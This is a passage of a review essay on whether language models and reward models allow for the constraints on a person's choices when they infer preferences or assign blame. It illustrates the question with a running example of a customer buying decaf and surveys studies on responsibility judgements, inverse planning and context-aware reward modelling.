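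The goal step might do harm in Mara's case, because a model that has to name the goal behind her buying decaf may guess that she wants to avoid caffeine, then use that guess as evidence. A summary that included the kiosk's menu would be safer. The questions that reduced the bias in Toyama's participants were likewise about the leader's influence and the writer's freedom rather than what the writer was trying to achieve.

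### Responsibility under orders

Judgements of blame are indirect evidence of how a model infers preferences, because a model that ignored orders and threats when assigning blame would probably ignore them when inferring preferences too.

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) assembled 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame, in Chinese and English, for *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The leader and the soldier who carries out the strike know that workers are cleaning inside one of them, but the general doesn't. The leader picks that building, and the strike injures the workers. The model rates each person's responsibility and blame separately, as "no", "low", "medium" or "high". Other stories come from a Reddit forum where people describe their quarrels and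 ask who was in the wrong. Two psychologists answered every question independently, and the researchers kept the ones on which the psychologists agreed.

Of 32 models, Grok-4.3 had the highest average agreement with the psychologists. It gave the same answer as they did on 56 per cent of the questions about responsibility and 60 per cent of those about blame. Always giving the most common answer would have matched theirs on about 41 per cent of the responsibility questions.

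Yu and colleagues also break the results down by voluntariness, meaning whether the person acted freely or under coercion, authority or pressure. The table gives the percentage of matching answers for five of the models.

| Model | Responsibility, under pressure | Responsibility, free | Blame, under pressure | Blame, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.2 | 70.1 | 56.2 | 55.7 |
| Grok-4.3 | 56.6 | 66.6 | 60.3 | 62.9 |
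| Kimi-K2.5 | 56.0 | 68.4 | 57.1 | 59.6 |
| Step-3.7-flash | 55.3 | 70.1 | 54.6 | 60.0 |
| Gemini-3.5-flash | 52.9 | 64.0 | 54.0 | 58.1 |

All five models matched the psychologists on responsibility less often when the person was under pressure, by 10 to 15 points. The difference was much smaller for blame, and for GPT-5-mini it was slightly reversed.

Models would produce this pattern on responsibility if they neglected pressure or if they excused people too readily, because the percentages count matching answers without showing whether the rest were too harsh or too lenient. The people under pressure also appear in different stories from the people who were free. In the constructed stories, a character's role determines whether he acts freely, and no version of the artillery story removes the soldier's orders while keeping everything else the same. The breakdown also leaves out questions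 where voluntariness was unclear or irrelevant, which is why both of GPT-5-mini's figures for responsibility are higher than its overall 57 per cent.

### Does the model register the constraint?

A model could give a wrong verdict because it did not register the order, or because it registered the order but did not use it. To distinguish these explanations, Yu and colleagues examined the internal activity of five open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use a model's activity just before its verdict to predict whether the person in the story had acted voluntarily. They trained similar probes for four other factors, such as whether the act was deliberate and whether the person had a duty to prevent the harm.

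The probes did better than chance in most middle and later layers. They detected deliberate action and duty best, with accuracy approaching 90 per cent in the larger models, while accuracy on voluntariness varied more between models. At least for the constructed stories, the probes were always tested on types of story left out of their training data, so they couldn't succeed simply by detecting the military setting. They may still have relied partly on words such as "ordered".

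A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the information may not affect the judgement. Gilbert, Pelham and Krull's distracted viewers, for example, remembered the topics but didn't allow for them. The researchers therefore pushed the models' activity towards or away from the pattern that the probe associated with acting freely, and checked whether the verdict became harsher or milder. In every model, this worked as predicted for more than half of the questions in at least one middle layer, where it also worked better than a random push of the same size.

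These models therefore contain a signal about whether someone acted freely, and changing it can change their verdicts. That counts against the idea that they can't detect constraints. The signal may still have too little influence on ordinary judgements, since the artificial change may be much larger than any a story produces. Deliberate action and duty also affected the verdicts more consistently than voluntariness did.

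Drawing attention to the constraint helped Toyama's participants. Yu and colleagues tried a similar approach with language models, using a "theory-guided" prompt that tells the model to consider all five factors before it answers. Averaged over the 32 models and both kinds of question, answers matched the psychologists' 41.9 per cent of the time with this prompt, 40.5 per cent with a prompt that allowed no reasoning, and 43.1 per cent with an ordinary instruction to reason step by step. The theory-guided prompt's effect varied between models, raising Kimi-K2.5's score on blame from 51 to 58 per cent and lowering Grok-4.3's on responsibility by two points. These scores measure agreement with two experts, so they can't show whether the prompt made models discount pressure more accurately.

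### Responding more than people do

Hosseini and colleagues instead varied whether Patient B could have known that the behaviour might damage his kidneys. In one version he knew. In another he didn't, but could easily have found out. In the last, neither he nor most people around him knew or had easy access to the information.

People's ratings of Patient B's responsibility and fault hardly changed, whereas the models' ratings fell sharply when he had no access to information about the risk. Nearly all of the 19 configurations were more sensitive to this than people were on every question. Among models without step-by-step reasoning, the share that gave the kidney to Patient A fell from 37.4 per cent when Patient B knew the risk to 12.6 per cent when he couldn't have known. When either a person or an AI agent had wrongly told him that the behaviour was safe, the models treated him much as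 if he had never had the information.

This result counts against a general neglect of circumstances, which would have made the models less sensitive than people. But being ignorant is different from having few options. Someone who smokes without knowing the risk has still chosen to smoke, and presumably likes it. His ignorance only means that his smoking isn't evidence that he would accept kidney damage in return.

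The models' ratings also depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether Patient B was responsible for being denied the transplant, which Hosseini and colleagues call "deprivation", models with reasoning switched on gave ratings close to people's, and the others gave lower ones. When asked whether the loss was Patient B's own fault, both groups of models were much more lenient than people. A researcher who asked only about fault would conclude that models are more lenient than people, which asking only about responsibility might not show. The models answered as simulated study participants, so some of their ratings may be predictions of what a participant would say.

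People and models can also differ in which circumstances change their judgments. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They then changed one feature of each dilemma by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with family. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points.

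In a survey of 132 people, family ties had the largest effect, at 12 points, and the stated benefits had the smallest, at 8. Most models reacted most strongly to the benefits. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas did not reliably predict whether its reactions would resemble theirs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half of the originals, but its reactions to family ties had a correlation of only 0.09 with theirs. OpenHermes-2.5, an older open model, agreed on 35 per cent of the originals, and its reactions to vivid suffering had a correlation of 0.61 with people's.

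These dilemmas concern what to do, and none of the changes gives anyone an order or removes an option. They are relevant to learned evaluators because developers often validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. A judge could agree with people on ordinary cases and still respond wrongly when the circumstances change. Sauter and Schirmer could strengthen or weaken a model's reactions by altering its internal activity, but a developer would first need to know how strong those reactions should be.

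### Strength and effort

The clearest sign of neglect comes from a simple game. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues described pairs of contestants trying to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength, which is the most force they can exert, and an effort, which is the share of that strength they use. The pair lifts the box if their combined force is at least its weight.

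Suppose Ana has a strength of 4 and uses 75 per cent of it, while Ben has a strength of 10 and uses 30 per cent. Each exerts a force of 3, and together they fail to lift a box that weighs 10. If Ben had used his full strength, the total would have been 13, enough to lift the box, but Ana's full strength would have raised it only to 7. In cases like this, people blame the stronger contestant who held back, whereas GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 gave the two about the same blame.

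When two contestants made the same effort, people gave them similar credit and blame. All three models gave the stronger contestant more credit after a success and the weaker one more blame after a failure, as if both could have lifted the same amount. A rule based on force alone predicted GPT-4's ratings well, with correlations of 0.71 for failures and 0.82 for successes. The best predictor of people's ratings combined effort with whether a different effort would have changed the result, and its correlations were 0.92 and 0.90.

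A contestant's strength limits what they can lift, just as the kiosk's menu limits what Mara can buy, while their effort reflects willingness. The prompts stated both strength and effort, but the models made little use of the information about strength. This is partly defensible when they assign credit, because a contestant who exerts more force contributes more to the lift, however much effort that takes. Blaming Ana as much as Ben is harder to defend, because nothing she could have done would have raised the box.

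All three models date from 2024, and OpenAI has since replaced them several times. Their agreement with people on blame also varied widely, from a correlation of −0.11 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.46 for GPT-4. The result is therefore a poor guide to how a current model would judge the same contestants.

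## Can language models infer what someone wants when some options were closed?

In the box-lifting game, three models made little use of each contestant's strength when they assigned blame. To work out what someone likes, an observer similarly needs to know which options the person had and which ones they knew about. For example, a diner might set out for one restaurant, find it closed and eat at another. Researchers have given language models this case and compared their answers with those of a method called inverse planning.

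### Reasoning from an action back to a wish

People plan by choosing an action based on what they want, know and can do. Inverse planning works backwards from the action. The observer assumes that people usually act sensibly on their wishes and beliefs, then asks which wishes and beliefs would make the action likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011), in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wants a book and wrongly believes that the library is open. If he is carrying a book due back the next day, he may know that the library is closed and be heading for the drop box.

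The calculation uses Bayes' rule, as the essay models do, but the observer infers wishes and beliefs together:

$$P(\text{wishes, beliefs} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{wishes, beliefs}) \times P(\text{wishes, beliefs})$$

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) compared this method with people's judgements. In their main example, a student leaves his office for lunch. Three food trucks sell Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food, but the campus has only two parking spots, so at least one truck is always missing. The student sees the Korean truck in the near spot but walks past it and around a building. He sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, then goes back and eats Korean food.

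The man walked past the Korean truck, probably because he hoped for something better, and turned back when he found the Lebanese truck in the far spot. On average, the 16 participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, although the Mexican truck wasn't there. When the far spot was empty, participants couldn't tell whether he had hoped for Lebanese or Mexican food.

Over 73 such scenes, inverse planning's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with participants' ratings of what the student liked. The correlation was only 0.72 for a simpler version that assumed he always knew where the trucks were. People evidently allow for what someone could see. They also allow for closures. In a second experiment, participants watched someone search for food and had to work out where three carts stood. If he looked at one cart and then ate at another, they considered that the first might be his favourite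 but closed.

Children make simpler inferences of this kind. Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) found in *The Child as Econometrician* that children's judgements about preferences match a basic economic model of choice. According to *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning*, preschoolers infer a preference when someone's picks differ from a random sample of what was available.

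The method can go wrong if it assumes people are more rational than they are. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman point out that people plan badly and make choices that are inconsistent over time. An observer who ignores this will interpret some mistakes as preferences.

### Choices with the menu in view

Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested how the available options affect what a choice reveals, which is the part of the problem that matters most for Mara. They gave 85 students 47 cards. Each card showed one to five options and marked the one somebody had picked. For about half of the students, the options were bags of sweets, and they ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. The other students saw sets of electric shocks and ranked the cards by how well the person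 tolerated one particular shock.

The researchers' model uses the formula that gave Mara's chance of buying decaf at the kiosk, but works backwards from a person's choice to how much they value what they chose. Suppose a sweet is worth either 1 or 2 to someone, and before they choose there is a 40 per cent chance that it is worth 2. That chance rises to 51 per cent if they pick it over one other sweet, and to 56 per cent if they pick it over two others. If it was the only sweet on offer, or was in every bag, the chance stays at 40 per cent.

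The students' rankings closely matched the model's, with rank correlations of 0.98 for sweets and 0.90 for shocks. In the sweets group, the students ranked the five cards with a single option last. Ranking the cards only by how likely someone who loved the sweet would be to take it would put those five first, because a person with one option is certain to take it. That ranking had a correlation of −0.51 with the students'.

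This need not conflict with the Castro experiments, in which readers inferred a good deal from assigned essays, because a ranking shows only which choices reveal more than others. A student who thought taking the only bag showed some liking for the sweet would still put that card last. The cards also made the lack of alternatives obvious, and Toyama's participants inferred less when questions drew their attention to the constraint. Not every student used the full menu. In the shocks group, a rule based on a single feature of the card fitted 21 of 39 students better than the model did.

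### The closed Japanese restaurant

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) turned the food-truck task into a written one for language models. A diner first sees that a Chinese restaurant is open. He walks past it, finds that a Mexican restaurant is also open, and continues until he can see a Japanese restaurant. Then he turns back and eats Chinese food. The Japanese restaurant is closed in one version and open in the other, but the diner's movements are the same in both.

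A small calculation shows why the closure matters. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that the diner likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second, or that he likes Chinese food best. Someone who prefers Japanese food would walk past the Chinese restaurant 95 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers Chinese food 5 per cent of the time. After the diner walks past it, the chance that he prefers Japanese food is therefore 95 per cent.

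If the Japanese restaurant is closed, both kinds of diner will go back for Chinese food, so going back is no evidence of preference. The chance that the diner prefers Japanese food stays at 95 per cent. If the restaurant is open, someone who prefers Japanese food would turn back only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for someone who prefers Chinese food. Turning back then cancels the earlier evidence, and the chance returns to 50 per cent.

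GPT-4o wrote the experiment's 20 possible explanations, each of which started with a probability of 5 per cent. In the researchers' structured method, GPT-4o took each explanation separately and estimated how likely a diner who fit it would be to make each possible move, given what he could see. A program then applied Bayes' rule to the estimates. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o update the probabilities directly. They also tried a single prompt covering all the steps, and two general methods for AI agents, ReAct and Reflexion, in which a model reasons or reflects repeatedly as it works.

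The table shows the probability that each method gave to the explanations that best fit the diner's behaviour, averaged over ten runs. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, the best explanation was that he liked Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. When it was open, three explanations fitted, including that he chose at random and that he went for convenience, and their combined starting probability was 15 per cent.

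| Method, using GPT-4o | Closed: Japanese, then Chinese, then Mexican | Open: no strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| Structured method | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| All steps in a single prompt | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Asked directly | 1.2% | 12.6% |

The structured method gave the ranking with Japanese food first a probability of 0.3 per cent when the restaurant was open and 48.4 per cent when it was closed. When GPT-4o answered directly, it gave that ranking 1.9 and 1.2 per cent respectively, both below the starting probability of 5 per cent. With ReAct and Reflexion, the model grew more confident in both cases that the diner preferred Chinese food.

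The agent methods led the model to treat the meal the diner settled for as the one he preferred, even though the prompts said which of the visible restaurants were open and that nobody can eat at a closed one. This error resembles correspondence bias.

Other faults could produce the same answer. The model could wrongly assume that the diner knew about the closure when he set out. His walk towards the Japanese restaurant would then no longer look like a search for Japanese food, and the meal would be the main evidence left. The model could also give too much weight to the last event, or make errors when it updates 20 probabilities at once.

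Gelpí and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people searching for objects in an apartment. The results suggest that keeping track of beliefs was part of the difficulty. On most types of question, GPT-4 identified the person's goal 43 to 48 per cent of the time, but when the person had updated a belief, it did so only 2.7 per cent of the time. People got 65 per cent of those questions right, and the structured method with GPT-4 got 80.4 per cent.

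In the restaurant task, an evaluator would be right to disregard the Chinese meal, but it would still have to infer that the diner likes Japanese food, which the diner never got to eat.

### Ten routes and seven models

The second experiment tested seven language models on ten routes. The routes were four walks, each repeated with different restaurants open, so any difference in the correct answer between versions of the same walk is due to the closures. The researchers compared each model's probabilities with those of an ideal observer, who assumes that the diner makes a random move 1 per cent of the time and thinks each restaurant has a 95 per cent chance of being open.

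The table gives the correlations with the ideal observer. In the third column, the language model, rather than a program, applied Bayes' rule.

| Model | Structured method | Model applies Bayes' rule | All steps in a single prompt | Asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | −0.10 |
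| Llama 3 8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Mixtral | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.68 | −0.06 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4o could estimate what each kind of diner would do and combine those estimates correctly, but it did neither reliably when asked directly for the answer. A general instruction to think step by step raised its correlation only to 0.26.

Smaller models had other problems. GPT-3.5 fell from 0.62 to −0.02 when it had to apply Bayes' rule itself, a failure of arithmetic rather than social judgement. Its estimates of what diners would do were also less accurate to begin with. So correspondence bias can't explain all of the poor results for direct answers.

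The correlations pool all ten routes, so they don't show how much each model's answer changed when a restaurant closed. Gelpí and colleagues also have no human baseline for these routes, and rely on the earlier finding that people's judgements in the food-truck task resemble an ideal observer's.

All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current models. GPT-4o reached a correlation of 0.80 when given a single detailed prompt, which suggests that a model trained to reason at length might work through the steps without being told to. Researchers could check this by giving newer models the same routes, since the published prompts describe the rooms, the restaurants and what is visible from each position.

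### Alice's lunches

Another experiment in the same paper is closer to Mara's kiosk. Carol has to book a restaurant for her colleague Alice's surprise birthday party, and she tries to work out what Alice likes from four of Alice's meals. Alice's favourites include Thai and Indian food. She eats Thai food once, when it is available. The other three times, she eats something else because of what is on offer, because she is in a small town with only fast food, coffee and doughnuts, or because she is ill and needs something plain.

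When asked directly, GPT-4o assigned a total probability of 62 per cent to the explanations that Alice loves comfort food, prefers cheap and filling meals, or prefers simple home cooking. It gave less than 5 per cent to Thai and Indian food combined. The structured method gave about 3 per cent to those three explanations and 37 per cent to Thai and Indian food.

This is fairly direct evidence of a language model mistaking constrained choices for preferences, because the descriptions stated what limited Alice's choice. But it comes from one story, and there was no version in which she ate the same meals with every option open. The structured method may also have succeeded partly by luck, because it rated Indian food almost as likely as Thai food even though Alice ate no Indian food in the four scenes.

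### When nobody lists the options

The restaurant prompts state which restaurants exist and which of the visible ones are open. Mara's receipts don't list what else the kiosk sold, so an assistant that reads them has to guess the other options. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use a language model to make such guesses. In one of their stories, two people at a food truck take bites from the same burrito. The language model lists other things they could have done, such as fetching a knife to divide it. It also scores each action on how well it satisfies their wish for the food, how much effort it takes and how much it exposes them to each other. A separate probability model then infers how much they wanted the burrito or how close they are.

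The cost of an action with interpersonal risk $r$, for a pair whose intimacy $I$ runs from 0 to 1, is

$$\text{cost} = \text{effort} + r\,(1-I)^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ controls how quickly discomfort falls as people become closer. If $\gamma$ is 1 and sharing a burrito has a risk of 4, the discomfort is 3 for colleagues with an intimacy of 0.25 and 1 for friends with an intimacy of 0.75. Colleagues who share must therefore have wanted the burrito more, or had no easy alternative.

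People's judgements fit this account. In an experiment with 239 participants, people treated sharing as weaker evidence of a close relationship when a safer way to share took more effort, for instance because the utensils were at another truck. Across six experiments with 1,554 people, the combined system's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with the average changes in participants' beliefs.

Chen and colleagues therefore varied the constraints, but they measured the effect on people. Their results show that a language model can suggest plausible alternatives for another program to use, but not whether the model would allow for those alternatives if someone asked it directly what the pair wanted. In Mara's case, a plausible guess could even be harmful, because most coffee kiosks sell regular coffee, and a model that filled in a typical menu would conclude that she had turned it down every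 morning.

### From a profile to a decision

Two other 2026 studies examine how models use information about a person, but neither varies the constraints on that person's choices. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. It scored 40.0 per cent with the full transcript and 39.2 per cent with no information about the person. Always giving the most common answer scored 40.7 per cent.

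The interviews did contain information about personality. When the transcript included the interviewer's follow-up questions, GPT-5's two guesses at a participant's personality type included a correct one 54 per cent of the time, up from 33 per cent without them. But knowing the type didn't help it predict the participant's decisions. Another model, which read the transcripts without seeing the participants' answers, found relevant evidence in about half of the cases it checked. The option this evidence favoured matched the participant's answer only 35 per cent of the time, while guessing the most common answer would have been right in 48 per cent of the same cases.

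This study predicts a choice from a description of a person, which is the reverse of Mara's problem, so it isn't evidence of correspondence bias. But even an hour of self-description helped little in predicting particular decisions, which is a reason to distrust a profile that turns a few choices into a general trait. With only 46 participants, the study could have missed an improvement of up to about three percentage points.

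An assistant can also apply a user's profile too widely. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. In the paper's benchmark, RPEval, a model receives a request and a remembered preference, and must decide whether to ignore the preference, take it into account or let it determine the answer. The prompt told the models to judge whether the preference applied, but when the right decision was to ignore it, DeepSeek-V3 was correct 38 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 28 per cent, GPT-5 12 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B 6 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for people.

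Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The three larger models fit that pattern, but the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. Their remedy applies inverse planning to the user's request. The model considers how the user would have worded the request if they had wanted the preference to count, then compares that with what they wrote. On a set of failures from a commercial assistant, this method handled every preference correctly in 73 per cent of cases, against 48 per cent for an ordinary prompt.

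RPEval assumes that the remembered preferences are true, so it doesn't test whether a model would have inferred them correctly. Its results suggest that a false preference could affect unrelated requests, because these models often use preferences that have nothing to do with the request. Even a model with a perfect score would get Mara's café order wrong if it had mistakenly recorded that she prefers decaf, because that preference is relevant to ordering her coffee. The assistant has to avoid the mistake earlier, when it reads her receipts.

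## Do reward models respond to the circumstances stated in the prompt?

A reward model's interpretation of Mara's receipts can be inferred only from its scores, for example by comparing its score for a reply that orders her a decaf from the café with its score for a reply that asks what she would like. If the prompt adds that the kiosk sold only decaf, the score for asking should rise relative to the score for ordering. Whether it does depends on what the model learned from its training comparisons.

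### What cancels in training

The score for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ can have three parts:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

The first part depends only on the prompt, the second only on the reply, and the third on how the two fit together. Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between the scores of two replies to the same prompt:

$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2) = b(y_1)-b(y_2)+c(x,y_1)-c(x,y_2)$$

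The term $a(x)$ cancels, so the comparisons carry no information about it. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) likewise note in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that preferences determine a reward only up to a constant shift. A model could score every reply lower when the prompt mentions a clinic kiosk, and the same replies would still win. The kiosk's menu can change which reply wins only through $c$. For that to happen, the model must have learned that a decaf-only menu makes ordering decaf a worse reply relative to asking.

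The invented scores below show two models that agree when the kiosk sold both drinks.

| Model | Kiosk's menu in the prompt | Reply orders decaf | Reply asks first | Difference | Chance that ordering decaf wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads mostly the reply | Regular and decaf | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Reads mostly the reply | Decaf only | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Uses the menu | Regular and decaf | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 73% |
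| Uses the menu | Decaf only | 0.4 | 1.4 | −1.0 | 27% |

The model that reads mostly the reply does react to the menu, but both of its scores fall by 1.2, so it still scores ordering decaf higher. Anyone who looked only at the score for the decaf reply would see it drop from 1.8 to 0.6 and might wrongly conclude that the model had discounted the purchases.

### Learning from the replies alone

In most preference datasets, each pair of replies appears with only one prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward model can therefore reduce its training loss by learning which replies look better, without learning how the prompt affects which reply is better. The data contradict this shortcut only if similar pairs of replies appear under different prompts and the preferred reply changes with the prompt.

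To see how much one reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, relied on the prompt, Mao and colleagues replaced each prompt with others drawn at random from the same dataset. The score differences between the two replies stayed centred on their original values, which suggests that the replies largely determined those differences. This is partly defensible, because a clear reply may deserve to beat a garbled one even when neither answers the question.

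Mao and colleagues then measure the "prompt-free" part of a difference in scores. They look for the number $d$ that someone would have to subtract to make the model indifferent between the two replies on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-d\big)\big]=\tfrac12$$

Here $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and the average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced those replies. The remainder after the subtraction is called "prompt-related". If the two menus in the coffee example are equally likely, the model that relies mostly on the reply has a prompt-free difference of 1.0 and no prompt-related remainder. The model that uses the menu has a prompt-free difference of 0, so its entire preference depends on the prompt.

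Their training method updates the model on pairs with a small prompt-free difference and postpones the rest. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two replies, the method raised average accuracy from 72 to 82 per cent for a model built on Llama-3-8B and from 66 to 75 per cent for one built on Mistral-7B.

Another of their experiments is closer to the kiosk example. They copied half of the comparisons in a dataset and added an instruction to each copy's prompt to make the reply as long or as short as possible, whichever made the reply people had rejected the right one. Each of these pairs of replies then appeared under two prompts, with a different reply correct under each, like the two coffee replies under the two menus.

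After ordinary training on this mixture, a small, one-billion-parameter model tended to prefer the replies that people had originally rejected, whatever the prompt. It averaged 46.4 per cent on RewardBench, against 52.0 per cent for a model trained only on the original comparisons. With the method that postpones pairs with large prompt-free differences, the average was 51.6 per cent. Adding examples in which the circumstances reverse the answer may therefore not be enough, at least for a small model that can learn an easier rule.

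### When a prompt contradicts the reply

Reward models for mathematics use the prompt more selectively. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested models that estimate whether a solution is correct, rather than models trained on Bradley-Terry comparisons. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks.

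| What the reward model saw | Qwen solutions, best of 16 | Llama solutions, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution with its own question | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution without a question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with another question | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| No reward model used | 64.4 | 24.8 |

Removing the question did little harm, probably because a worked solution repeats much of the problem. But pairing the Llama solutions with the wrong questions made the reward model useless, and changing only the numbers in a question disturbed the scores more than removing it did. The scores of these models evidently depend on details in the prompt when those details conflict with the reply.

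That ability may not help with constrained choices. A reply that orders decaf is consistent with both a list of decaf receipts and a decaf-only menu. But the menu makes the receipts weaker evidence of what Mara likes, and a model could check every fact in the reply against the prompt without taking that into account.

### Rewarding replies that fit the prompt

One remedy is to give the reward model a separate measure of how closely a reply follows its prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version called CARP, which trains a decoder to reconstruct a numerical summary of the prompt from the reply alone. If the reconstruction is poor, the reply probably has little to do with the prompt. The decoder trains on 20,000 prompts, each with four replies by different writers or models, so that it learns what the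 replies share rather than any one style. For each pair of replies being compared, CARP adds the difference between their reconstruction errors to the Bradley-Terry penalty.

The decoder ranked the original reply above a longer or more flattering rewrite in 87.7 per cent of 300 pairs. It did not distinguish the replies people chose from those they rejected, scoring 48.7 per cent, so it provides information that the human labels don't. The gains in the finished reward models were moderate. RRM in the table below is an earlier method that adds artificial comparisons to the training data.

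| RewardBench accuracy | Ordinary training | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.5% | 75.5% | 74.5% |

A narrower test used pairs of long replies, one of which strayed slightly off topic. The ordinary 9B model chose the on-topic reply exactly half the time, and CARP did so 64.2 per cent of the time. With CARP, accuracy on safety questions fell from 89.7 to 88.2 per cent. Lu, Yang and colleagues attribute this drop to the need for a good answer to a harmful request to depart from what the request asks for.

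A similar problem could arise in Mara's case. Ordering decaf and asking her what she wants are both on topic, but a prompt full of decaf receipts may be easier to reconstruct from the reply that mentions decaf. CARP makes a reward model more responsive to the subject of a prompt, but the results on RewardBench and the off-topic rewrites don't show whether the model responds better to a circumstance that changes what the prompt implies.

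### Preferences that reverse with the context

Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every pair of replies comes with two contexts that reverse which reply is better. For instance, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One reply stresses nutrition and history, and the other stresses sales. The first is better if the student is taking a nutrition class, and the second if the student is preparing for a business competition.

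The context is either a criterion, which states what a good reply should contain, or a scenario, which only describes the user's situation. Without context, the two replies are equally likely to be correct. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Evaluator | No context | Criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| Mistral reward model (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
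| The same Mistral model after training on such pairs | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| People, 100 examples of each kind | – | 97.0 | 95.0 |

This is good evidence that reward models can respond to stated circumstances. But the untrained models did worse with scenarios, where they had to infer the better reply from the situation, than with criteria, and a kiosk's menu is more like a scenario. The task was also fairly easy, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples to make the context decisive.

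The same models often ignored a context that went against their usual preferences. When the prompt asked for bad examples and said that poor replies should get higher ratings, a model that followed these instructions would have disagreed with people's normal choices most of the time. On real conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the Mistral reward model still agreed with those choices 64.8 per cent of the time. The specially trained version agreed 51.8 per cent of the time, so it had mostly stopped following its usual preferences but hadn't reversed them.

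Pitis and colleagues also show how a missing circumstance contributes to a reward model's error. Let $\Delta_c$ be the correct difference in value between two replies in the true context $c$. Let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's difference in that context, and $\hat\Delta_{\hat c}$ its difference in the context it assumes. Then

$$|\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \le |\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c-\hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

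Suppose the correct difference between ordering decaf and asking is −1.0 when the kiosk sells only decaf. A model would estimate −0.6 if it took the menu into account, but the prompt doesn't mention the menu, so the model's estimate is based on a normal one and comes out at 1.0. Of the total error of 2.0, 0.4 comes from poor judgement and 1.6 from the wrong menu. Stating the menu in the prompt would remove the 1.6, provided that the model used it.

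### What a model takes from a person's history

Some reward models receive a user's earlier comparisons in the prompt, so that the same reply can score differently for different people. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested two small models of this kind, with half a billion and one billion parameters, on simulated users. When they swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes, only 14.05 per cent of the previously correct predictions changed.

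The models did make some use of the history. On one dataset, including it raised the smaller model's accuracy on its training examples from 48 to 97 per cent. But accuracy on new examples was only 53 per cent, so the model had probably learned to recognise particular histories from their wording rather than to work out what the user liked. With accuracy so close to chance, many of the predictions that didn't change had probably been right only by chance.

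The method that Wang and colleagues propose adjusts a small set of the model's weights $W$ after each past comparison:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k_{\text{chosen}}-k_{\text{rejected}})^\top$$

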